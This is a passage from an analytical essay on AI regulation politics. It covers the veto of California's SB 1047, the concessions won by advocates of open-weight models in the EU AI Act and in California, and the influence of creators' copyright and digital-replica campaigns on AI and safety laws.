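In a letter on 15 August, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California took the unusual step of encouraging Newsom to veto a state bill. They included Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. Roll Call (2024) quotes them as saying that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, soon called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She denied a Politico report that she opposed it because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress.

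Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener for the August amendments, particularly for public reporting, and supported the whistleblower protections. But they still opposed the bill as a whole and said the state should defer to Congress on this subject.

These letters are hard to separate from the companies' campaign. KQED reports that people promoting AI had rallied Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help stop the bill, and OpenAI's letter cited both Lofgren and Pelosi. The members may well have believed what they wrote, and Lofgren had long worked on AI policy. Either way, prominent Democrats were now asking a Democratic governor to do what the industry wanted.

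### Newsom's reasons and the industry's

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous. It did not consider whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. It was also not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

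No major company had asked California to regulate smaller models too. Developers did not want this, and the investors who opposed the bill would have strongly objected. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

The objection about size has some merit. The Assembly committee had acknowledged that a model below the threshold might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The state could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only new legislation could have lowered the $100 million limit, so a dangerous model that cost less would have escaped the bill. That was a better reason to amend the limit than to leave the largest models without the bill's duties. Newsom's signing of SB 53 in 2025 also suggests that size was not the real obstacle,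 because that law is aimed at the largest developers too.

Newsom's second reason resembles the argument Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made in Europe, that the law should regulate applications. It also fits his record on other bills. Roll Call cites a count of 17 AI-related bills that he signed that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency. But he exaggerated when he wrote that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties fell on the developer and concerned the risk of mass casualties and similar harms, so a company that used the model to sort its email would have had no duties under it.

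The third reason resembles Lofgren's. In August she had supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to praise the federal AI Safety Institute's work. He or his staff may have taken them from her letter, or the phrase may simply be a common one. House Science Committee Democrats published her response to the veto, in which she repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

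However, Newsom rejected the argument that OpenAI and the trade associations had relied on most. He disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention open-source models, liability or the cost to start-ups. He also did not repeat the complaints about identity checks on cloud customers and shutdown requirements in the California Chamber of Commerce's veto request of 6 September.

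In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom shared the industry's general worry about innovation, and he opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The message doesn't show whether companies persuaded him. A governor who had given in to lobbying would have good reason to choose arguments that sounded independent of it. Still, if the companies' specific objections had decided the matter, at least a few of them would probably appear in the message.

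Newsom announced a group of experts to help design better rules. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's recommendations later shaped SB 53.

### Why the split did not save the bill

Anthropic entered the debate late. When it sent its first letter, the trade associations had been lobbying against the bill for more than two months, and Newsom had already warned against regulating too much. Anthropic gave the bill a qualified endorsement a week before the Assembly vote, and Musk endorsed it two days before the vote, which left little time to win over other companies.

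Support for the bill within the industry was also much weaker than the opposition. Musk called his decision to support it a tough one. Anthropic gave Newsom a list of the bill's remaining faults, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and did not ask him to sign. It also wrote that strategies for reducing AI risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and Newsom said much the same when he explained his veto. The opposing companies plainly told him to reject the bill, and several trade associations repeated the message for them.

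A divided industry helps a bill most when it reassures politicians who fear looking hostile to business. California's legislators hardly needed that reassurance, since large majorities had backed the bill before any major developer did. Newsom might have found it useful, but Democrats in Congress had written letters opposing the bill, so he could reject it without appearing to break with his party. Favourable polls and support from Hollywood performers did not outweigh this opposition.

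The split among AI companies therefore probably meets the definition of decisive for SB 1047's wording, but not for its veto. Without Anthropic's intervention, the reasonable care clause would probably have looked different, and more of the early penalties might have survived. Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill anyway. If Anthropic had joined the opposition, he would have had one more reason to refuse, and if it had endorsed the bill without reservations, Google, Meta and OpenAI would still have opposed it.

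Wiener could have sought stronger support from Anthropic, which had promised to back the bill if he accepted all its requests. That would have meant giving up the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and much of the protection for whistleblowers, and there is no sign that other developers would then have backed the bill too. OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted frontier models regulated nationally, which no amendment to a state bill could have achieved.

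## What did advocates of open-weight models win, and how?

Some of SB 1047's opponents, a loose alliance in favor of open-weight models, lost the vote in the legislature but still changed how the bill treated those models. The alliance had already gained an exemption in the EU AI Act in December 2023, and in July 2024 the US Commerce Department advised the government not to restrict open models for the time being. These concessions helped small developers and people who modify other companies' models much more than they helped Meta, the largest developer in the alliance.

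### Why common safety duties fit open weights badly

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, even to remove its safeguards, and share the altered version. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model can still share it elsewhere. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. People can also run an open model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it.

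These facts come from *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report in which NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave its advice. The report adds that very large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands are more likely to work.

A company can meet a duty to shut down a dangerous model or watch for misuse if the model runs only on its own servers, but not once other people have copies on their own computers. Regulators have the same problem, because the European Commission's power to recall a model would not retrieve the copies people already have.

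Altering a model can also take very little training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that, according to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI says a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 total.

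People who want safety laws to cover open models start from the same facts. Open models lack what *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) calls an "undo button", so a release can permanently help scammers or people with worse intentions. If a developer can do nothing after release, lawmakers have more reason to require careful testing beforehand. Meta can also do this testing just as well as OpenAI can.

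The case for exempting open models rests partly on their benefits. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have used open models to audit training data and to discover how easily safeguards break. Hospitals and banks can run them without sending confidential data to a developer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. These benefits are good reasons not to ban open release, but weaker reasons to excuse developers from testing, since a tested model is just as useful to a hospital.

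A better argument for an exemption is that liability for strangers' modifications may stop even a careful developer from releasing a model at all.

### Who was in the alliance

Meta moved to open release partly by accident. In February 2023 it announced its language model Llama and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. Somebody leaked them a week later. Meta tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, according to Björkegren.

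Meta (2023) published a list of supporters with the release. The list included at least four people from Andreessen Horowitz, a vice-president of Nvidia, the chief technology officer of Hugging Face and many academics. IBM and Meta later launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other members and collaborators, including the chip makers AMD and Cerebras and the physics laboratory CERN.

The companies had commercial reasons to take part. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in August 2024 that it was a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to whoever runs open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts the models, and Mistral was building its business on them.

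Other advocates of open-weight models had little or no money at stake. In July 2023, Creative Commons, the think tank Open Future and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION joined Hugging Face and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub in a paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Academics wanted models they could take apart for research, not for commercial gain. Mozilla is harder to place, because it campaigns for openness but also has products and investments.

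The second group gave the first a respectability that companies could not have bought. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from 31 October 2023, called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its signers included the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased algorithms. Other signers were Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Cédric O, Meta's Yann LeCun and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Nine days later in Brussels, Barrot's government opposed any rules for foundation models.

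In 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo cited the statement in their letter against SB 1047. Members of Congress are far more comfortable citing Ressa and Schneier than citing Mistral.

Business groups used the same method in California. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) publicised a statement against SB 1047 by researchers at several University of California campuses. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) described the bill as gradually phasing out open-source AI near the frontier, and listed academia and civil society among those who had "voiced support for open-source AI development". Many academics and civil society groups had, but people can support open development and still want the largest developers to test their models.

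The non-profits' requests were more modest. The July 2023 paper asked the EU not to regulate people merely for collaborating on open components or putting them in public repositories. For foundation models, it requested proportionate requirements that took account of open development, not a complete exemption. It also said that openness alone could not ensure good outcomes and that AI needed regulation, points the business letters did not make.

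### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The final Act excuses some developers of open general-purpose models from three duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these as keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

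To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for it. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* explains that a licence fails if it allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 2 licence required such permission above 700 million monthly users.

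The exemption does not cover models that cross the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) reports that 25 models had crossed it by February 2025, including Mistral Large 2.

The Act has separate exemptions for open-source tools and for finished open-source AI systems, but a system loses its exemption if its use is high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and even then they need to document only their changes.

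It is unclear who secured the exemption for models. Parliament's June 2023 text already had some protection for open-source components. The Star's *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) reported that the broader version appeared in a compromise document that circulated among lawmakers on 7 December, during the last round of talks. VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* treated the exemption as a success for Mistral's lobbying. The timing is consistent with that, since France had just spent a month resisting the rules on models. But Mistral had asked for no duties on models at all, and it got an exemption from paperwork that soon stopped covering its own largest models.

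Open Future, which had signed the July paper, thought the exemption went too far. It had proposed light documentation duties for every model and heavier ones for the most advanced, which is roughly what the Act contained before negotiators added the exemption. Paul Keller argued in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that documentation is normal practice in well-run open-source projects and easy for them to provide. He argued that the exemption would let open models be less transparent than closed ones and encourage companies to choose an open licence just to avoid the duties.

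Keller's objection seems right. In its FAQ, the Commission defends the exemption on the grounds that the openness of these models provides transparency. But the weights do not reveal what data a developer used or how it trained and tested the model. The July 2023 paper made this point and concluded that documentation mattered more for AI than for ordinary software.

Mistral's open model Mixtral avoided the EU AI Act's safety-testing duty because it fell below the Act's threshold, not because of the exemption for open models. Closed models of that size have no such duty either. Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023) nonetheless complained that the Act left the problem of open-source models unsolved, pointing out that Mistral released Mixtral, which matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on many tests, two days after the political deal.

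Open-source advocates also won a small change to the code of practice. Its third draft no longer required developers to have an acceptable use policy, a change Osborne credits to the advocates' input. The change is easy to defend, because a developer can hardly enforce such a policy when it cannot see how people use its model.

### What changed in SB 1047

Legislators revised the clauses on shutdown and modified models twice in the summer of 2024.

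| | Bill as of 5 June | Committee amendments, 18 June | Final bill, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to stop every copy on machines that it or a computing-cluster operator controls, with an obscure exception for some licences | Modified and unmodified copies count only if the developer controls them | Same limit; shutdown and deletion no longer named as court remedies |
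| **When somebody who fine-tunes a model becomes its responsible developer** | Above 25% of the original computing power | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost is also above $10 million |
| **Harm the bill covers** | Includes dangerous abilities that appear only after outside experts modify the model | Harm that the model or a modified copy "caused or enabled" | Harm that it caused or "materially enabled" |

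The shutdown amendment is the easiest to trace. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build shutdown into their models and might be held responsible for uses they could not control. The committee quoted this complaint in its analysis, then narrowed the definition of shutdown. It also explained that the shutdown capability could be in the hardware that runs a model, so the models people download would not need to contain a kill switch.

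In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz objected that the duty still applied to all covered models, whoever controlled them, and that hackers could exploit a kill switch. The first claim was a strained reading of the June text, which counted even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" and covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The final bill made that reading harder to support.

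The rule on modified models needed work regardless of lobbying. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early analysis on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill had no reasonable definition of a derivative model. A company could have avoided the law by training somebody else's model much further, and the original developer might have been held responsible for the result. Setting a threshold for further training fixed both problems.

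For very large models, the fixed number also ended the original developer's responsibility sooner than the earlier percentage would have. The two rules were close for a model trained with 10^26 operations, since 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, the old rule would have kept the original developer responsible until somebody added 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about eight times the new threshold.

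The August amendments added the $10 million minimum and barred any agency from changing it. Calvin describes this as protecting the open-source ecosystem, and it did protect people who fine-tune models. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting Llama would have had no duties as a developer under the bill. Even before the amendments, the bill placed its duties on whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold, so Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to warn that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

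Meta gained much less from the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* noted that Meta's largest planned Llama model was the only open one near the bill's main threshold, and that all the duties would fall on Meta. Meta remained partly responsible for any modification below the fine-tuning threshold, including those it had most reason to fear, since removing a model's safeguards would never require spending $10 million. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training.

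The phrase "materially enabled" gave Meta some protection, but Calvin says it only restated ordinary liability law, so it was more a reassurance than a concession.

### The Commerce Department's advice to wait

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department received 332 public comments. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, urged the government to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models.

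NTIA based its answer on marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. For example, restricting a chatbot achieves little if it gives a would-be poisoner only information available in a library. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not rule them out for the future. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency's reason was that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" even if one could predict a model's performance perfectly.

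It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and restrict access if the risks grew. One suggestion was to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones. That delay could give officials some warning, because they would see what a closed model can do before everyone could download something similar.

NTIA acknowledged that without better monitoring, evidence of a serious risk might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model. It also wrote that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. So the recommendation made sense on the evidence of 2024, but only if the government then built the monitoring system.

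Federal policy continued to follow the advice to permit open models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration, which had already revoked Biden's order, abandoned the whole rule that May, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. A Commerce Department centre also did some monitoring that year, testing DeepSeek's open models.

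### Which concessions had a sound technical reason

The limit on the shutdown duty is the easiest to justify, because without it the duty would in effect have banned open release without saying so. The Chamber's complaint came before the amendment and may well have prompted it, but any competent legislator who understood the problem would have had to fix it.

The thresholds for people who modify models also make sense. The EU set its threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and California's bill, SB 1047, used 30% for a model at the bill's main threshold. Different companies and politicians shaped the two rules, which suggests that the proportions are similar for practical reasons. This is not strong evidence, because the Commission wrote its guidelines after SB 1047 and could have borrowed the idea. The exact figures are arbitrary, since even a small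 amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

The EU's documentation exemption has the weakest technical justification. Open developers can write documentation as easily as closed ones, and a respected open-source group said so at the time. It is sensible to spare a volunteer in Brazil from appointing an EU representative, but a size limit could do that. The alliance's popularity and France's resistance to the model rules explain the exemption better than its merits do.

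Even there, the largest open developers did not get what they wanted. Both the EU and California made companies meet safety duties for their most powerful models, even if they gave those models away. This suggests that Meta's lobbying was not the main force behind these clauses. Legislators seem to have been more willing to help researchers, hobbyists and start-ups, partly because the non-profits had made a convincing case for them.

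### How the alliance changed in 2025 and 2026

Whether a company released open models stopped being a reliable sign of which side it was on. OpenAI had kept its main language models closed since GPT-3, but in August 2025 it released gpt-oss, which anyone could download. Google already offered its open Gemma models. Meta moved towards closed models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it made open, and it released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026. All three companies signed the July 2026 letter in support of open weights, so a company could now support open release while keeping its best model closed.

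Chinese developers became central to the argument, though they did not join the alliance. Björkegren notes that they tend to release their weights while many American developers do not, and Lee and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1 model as a real rival to the best systems of its time. Andreessen Horowitz had already warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would help China catch up. A newer and stronger version of this argument is that if a US law discouraged American companies from releasing open models, businesses that wanted one could download a Chinese model instead, and the law would have done little for safety.

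The same facts can support an argument for restrictions. OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek appeared to have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation explains much of the Chinese models' strength, those models are weaker evidence that openness produces innovation. But distillation is a poor reason to regulate American open models, since developers can distil a closed model through ordinary paid access. Closed developers also have a commercial interest in complaining about distillation, because distilled models compete with theirs at lower prices.

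In the American states, the argument has shifted from who should be exempt to what the law should require. In 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended California's SB 53 so that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee pointed out that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to have that ability. It also added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which spared small developers, both open and closed. An open-weight company can publish a safety plan as easily as any other company, so a disclosure law gives it much less reason to ask for special treatment.

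The alliance objected to the new bills anyway. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the RAISE Act as "representatives of the open source AI community", but its first argument was about how the bill would affect frontier labs.

Newer proposals could revive the technical problem. Massachusetts's plan for independent evaluations every four months would work for an open model before release, but a later evaluation might find a danger that the developer could not remove from copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the government would have to block an open model before anyone downloaded it.

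## What have creators and publishers won in AI laws, and has it helped safety rules?

The EU AI Act excuses many open-weight developers from documenting their models, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, the two duties that creators and publishers wanted most. Creators have also won a disclosure law in California and several laws on digital replicas, and in Britain they stopped a plan to loosen copyright. Some creators also campaigned for safety rules, with much less success.

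### Why the creative industries lobby well

Developers train foundation models on billions of texts, images and recordings. Many are under copyright, and developers have often copied these without permission or payment. They argue that a model learns patterns and does not store the works. Rights holders reply that training involves making copies, and that the model competes with the people whose work it was trained on. American courts are deciding whether such copying is fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out.

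Publishers and record companies know what they own and roughly what a licence might earn, so they can see what they stand to lose. They already had trade associations, unions and royalty-collecting societies, so they did not have to build a lobby. The public also knows and likes many of these groups' members. In November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, sent a letter asking for a legal right to object to AI replicas. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench signed it, and Equity counted more than 5,000 members among the signatories, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Safety campaigners, by contrast, have to win public support for preventing a disaster that has no victims yet.

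The creative industries are less united than they appear in their letters. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike against the studios in 2023, partly over AI. Studios want to be paid when developers train AI on their films, but they might also want to use digital replicas of actors.

### The EU's training-data duties

After ChatGPT came out, authors' societies, publishers and music companies pressed for copyright duties on model developers. Parliament's June 2023 text required developers to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. In November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE and its allies argued that existing copyright law, with its opt-out, could deal with the problem.

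The copyright duties survived the negotiations fairly easily. Spain's draft of 5 November applied them to every developer, and when France, Germany and Italy objected a few days later, it was mainly to risk duties and sanctions. Those governments had said they could accept transparency, and a summary of data costs much less than testing a model. France also had to consider its large film, music and publishing industries, not only Mistral.

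The final law requires a summary of all the content used for training, so developers do not have to work out which works are in copyright. Developers must also have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, the opt-out rule applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. This was a valuable gain for creators, because developers could otherwise avoid the opt-outs by training in the United States.

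The exemption for open models suggests creators' influence mattered. Legislators exempted open developers from documenting their tests but kept the copyright duties, even though a model's weights reveal neither how the developer tested it nor what data it was trained on. Creators had a well-organised lobby to defend the copyright duties, while few besides groups like Open Future defended the documentation duty.

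The summary became less useful to creators when the Commission settled its format in July 2025. Most developers have to name only the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much material they took from each. A large newspaper can probably find itself on such a list, but a novelist cannot tell from it whether a developer used a particular novel. A coalition of creators' organisations called the Commission's measures a missed opportunity.

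### How British creators stopped the opt-out plan

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner had opted out. British law had an exception for data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The government also asked for views on three alternatives: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, and allowing data mining with no opt-out.

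The proposal displeased both sides. UK Music, which represents the music industry, objected that consent must be "obtained, never assumed", and a group representing individual creators thought they would be unable to opt out large numbers of works. Several model developers worried instead that opting out would be so easy that the exception would achieve little. OpenAI feared having to check its data again before each training run. Google supported a modified version of the proposal.

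Campaigners often cite 88% support for compulsory licences and 3% for the UK government's opt-out plan. Those figures come from the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and cover only the roughly 10,100 people and organisations that replied to its consultation through an online form. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added about 1,400 emailed replies and gives 81% for compulsory licences, 10% for leaving the law alone and still 3% for the opt-out plan.

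The consultation was not a representative poll, and more than 3,000 of the replies used templates circulated by campaigners. The figures do show how thoroughly one side had organised. Officials noted that the most popular option would leave copyright law largely the same, so about nine in ten respondents were asking the government not to weaken existing law.

### The contest between Lords and Commons

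Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and independent member of the House of Lords, wanted to make developers disclose the works they used. She attached the demand to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill mostly about other subjects. The Lords can amend and delay bills but usually give way to the elected House of Commons. The Lords voted against the government five times over Kidron's demand.

| Lords vote in 2025 | What the Lords wanted | For | Against |
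|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | Transparency and copyright amendments | 145 | 126 |
| **12 May** | Regulations requiring disclosure by AI companies | 272 | 125 |
| **19 May** | A revised disclosure duty | 287 | 118 |
| **2 June** | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on disclosure | 242 | 116 |
| **4 June** | The same draft bill, after the Commons had refused it | 221 | 116 |

The Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected the amendments each time. By 3 June the vote was 317 to 185, according to Vaz (2025), a member of Parliament. The official reason for refusing the 19 May disclosure duty was that it would cost public money, which is traditionally for the Commons to decide. In June the Commons refused the ministerial statement and draft legislation for different reasons. It said the statement was unnecessary because the bill already required a report on the subject,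 and that it was inappropriate to demand draft legislation within three months of that report.

On 11 June Michael Berkeley, a composer and member of the Lords, proposed a disclosure duty designed to avoid the objection about public money. Developers would have had to state publicly which copyrighted works they used and how they obtained them, and copyright owners would have enforced the duty themselves in court, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief. The Lords gave way that day. The Act instead requires the government to publish an economic assessment and a report within nine months, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025).

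When the report came out in March 2026, the government abandoned its preference for an opt-out. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said it "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). An article in the National Law Review credits rights holders with a "well-coordinated campaign". Their opposition probably mattered a lot, since the government gave it as a reason. But the government also said the evidence was weak and doubted that an exception would bring much AI training to Britain, because companies could keep training in the United States. The developers' lack of enthusiasm made the plan easier to drop.

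The same campaign never got its disclosure duty, despite winning five votes in the Lords. British creators were able to defend existing law but not add to it, which fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that existing policy has a large advantage.

Their position had changed little by December 2026. In August the government responded to Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, by saying it was still considering the idea. In October Parliament's Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked in a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would start. Existing copyright law is also less useful to creators than it sounds. The High Court ruled against the picture agency Getty Images because the disputed model, which its developer had trained abroad,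 contained no copies of Getty's pictures. Getty has appealed.

### Fair use and the Anthropic settlement

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to protect training on copyrighted work as fair use, arguing that the United States could otherwise lose to China in AI. Google made a similar request. More than 400 Hollywood figures signed a letter opposing both requests. Anthropic's submission focused on security and chip exports and did not raise copyright.

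Anthropic had been reticent, but authors were still suing it for downloading books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion.

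The settlement gave authors a large payment, which they had not won from any legislature. It also gave other developers a reason to buy licences before a court examined their data. But the payment was for piracy, so a developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it could still rely on the judge's view of fair use, though other judges may disagree.

The case also explains why both sides care so much about disclosure. The authors had a strong claim because they could identify which books Anthropic had downloaded. A law requiring every developer to publish such a list could expose some of them to similar claims. Although the requirement seems administrative, it might cost a developer far more than a safety audit.

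### Why AI companies accept laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a realistic imitation of a person's voice or appearance. California's AB 2602 makes some contracts for replicas unenforceable if they do not properly describe the intended use and the performer had no lawyer or union negotiating for them. The state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, had made the bill a priority, along with AB 1836, which protects dead performers. Governor Newsom signed both in September 2024 and another bill on performers' likenesses, SB 683, in October 2025.

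The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a national right to control replicas of one's voice and appearance. OpenAI, IBM and Google's YouTube have supported it, alongside SAG-AFTRA and the large record companies. The bill mainly targets people who make or distribute unauthorised replicas and tools designed for that purpose, so developers of general models would have little to change. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, so their support for this bill is better explained by how little it would require of them than by a general liking for regulation. Supporting it also earns these developers goodwill without committing them to anything on catastrophic risk.

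### What performers' support did for SB 1047

Performers were among the best-known supporters of SB 1047. On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others asked Newsom to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They thanked him for the replica laws and said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women had sent their own letters.

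It is debatable whether the union and the actors shared the bill's purpose. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which published an account of the campaign from the bill's supporters, said the union's letter read as if the union would support almost any law against AI. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted there, complained that some of the actors did not even believe in catastrophic risk. This seems an unfair description of the later letter, which dealt directly with grave threats from AI, and of Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had followed the subject for years. Legislators also rarely ask whether a bill's supporters have the right motives.

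Motives do matter when supporters have to choose what to fight for. SAG-AFTRA's main demands were the replica bills, which Newsom had signed a week before the Hollywood letter, so the union could hardly have made its praise for them conditional on his signing SB 1047 too. Astral Codex Ten suspected that he signed several lesser AI bills to make the veto look better. That is possible, but he may simply have agreed with the performers about replicas and disagreed with them about SB 1047.

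In a letter published by NAVA (2024), an association of voice actors, a group of organisations asked Newsom on 19 September to sign both SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, and AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about their training data. Newsom signed AB 2013, which was closer to the groups' own interests, and vetoed SB 1047 in the same weekend. This suggests that performers' support was not enough to get a safety bill signed, though the comparison is rough because AB 2013 asked much less of developers and attracted a much smaller campaign against it.

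### Does disclosing training data make AI safer?

Transparency about training data is the provision most likely to unite the two causes, because it also helps safety researchers. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford University found suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B, a large collection of links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. They could do so because the collection was public. Knowing the data can also help an evaluator judge whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers.

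The laws that creators have won provide little information that is useful for safety. An evaluator can learn almost nothing from a list of large websites about whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. Berkeley's amendment would have been even less useful for safety, because developers would not have had to disclose works they had licensed. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to get creators paid, but it would have let a developer train a model on a dangerous scientific text without disclosing it, as long as the developer had paid the publisher.

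Safety laws mostly require different information, such as how a developer tests its models and what incidents it has had. A legislature can require either kind of transparency without the other, as California did in 2024.

### When copyright and safety demands compete

The British contest showed that a copyright campaign can put other protections at risk. On 4 June 2025 the minister Margaret Jones warned the Lords that their persistence could cause the whole data bill to fail, including new offences for making intimate deepfakes and a system to give researchers access to information about online safety. Her opponents answered that the Commons could save the bill at any time by offering a compromise, as the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows. They were right about the procedure, and the bill passed a week later. But the government also had a point,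 because each further round delayed measures that almost everybody supported.

Some members of the Lords saw creators' rights and safety as connected causes. In the final debate, the Conservative Michael Forsyth asked what the technology companies would come for after creative work, and suggested health data and the protection of children. Kidron had long campaigned for children's safety online. The alliance had more to do with distrust of large technology companies than with concern about severe harm from frontier models.

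Copyright may have helped to delay a British law on frontier safety. Labour had planned a short bill to make developers submit their most powerful models for testing. The *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that ministers had put it off in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. They also wanted to avoid a disagreement with the Trump administration, so copyright was probably not the only cause. No such bill had become law by December 2026. Combining the two subjects gave the bill more potential supporters, but a fairly narrow safety measure then had to wait for the government to settle a copyright dispute on which it admitted there was no consensus.

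Copyright and safety also divide companies differently. Anthropic, the developer most useful to safety campaigners, endorsed SB 53 in the same month that it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code but rejected its copyright chapter, and later sued to block AB 2013. If the EU had offered the code only as a whole, xAI might not have signed any of it.

Creators may have done more for safety laws by defending the states' power to pass them. Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep the state's law on voice replicas, and it was among the opponents when the US Senate voted in 2025 on restricting state AI laws.

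## Why did weaker bills become law in California and New York in 2025?

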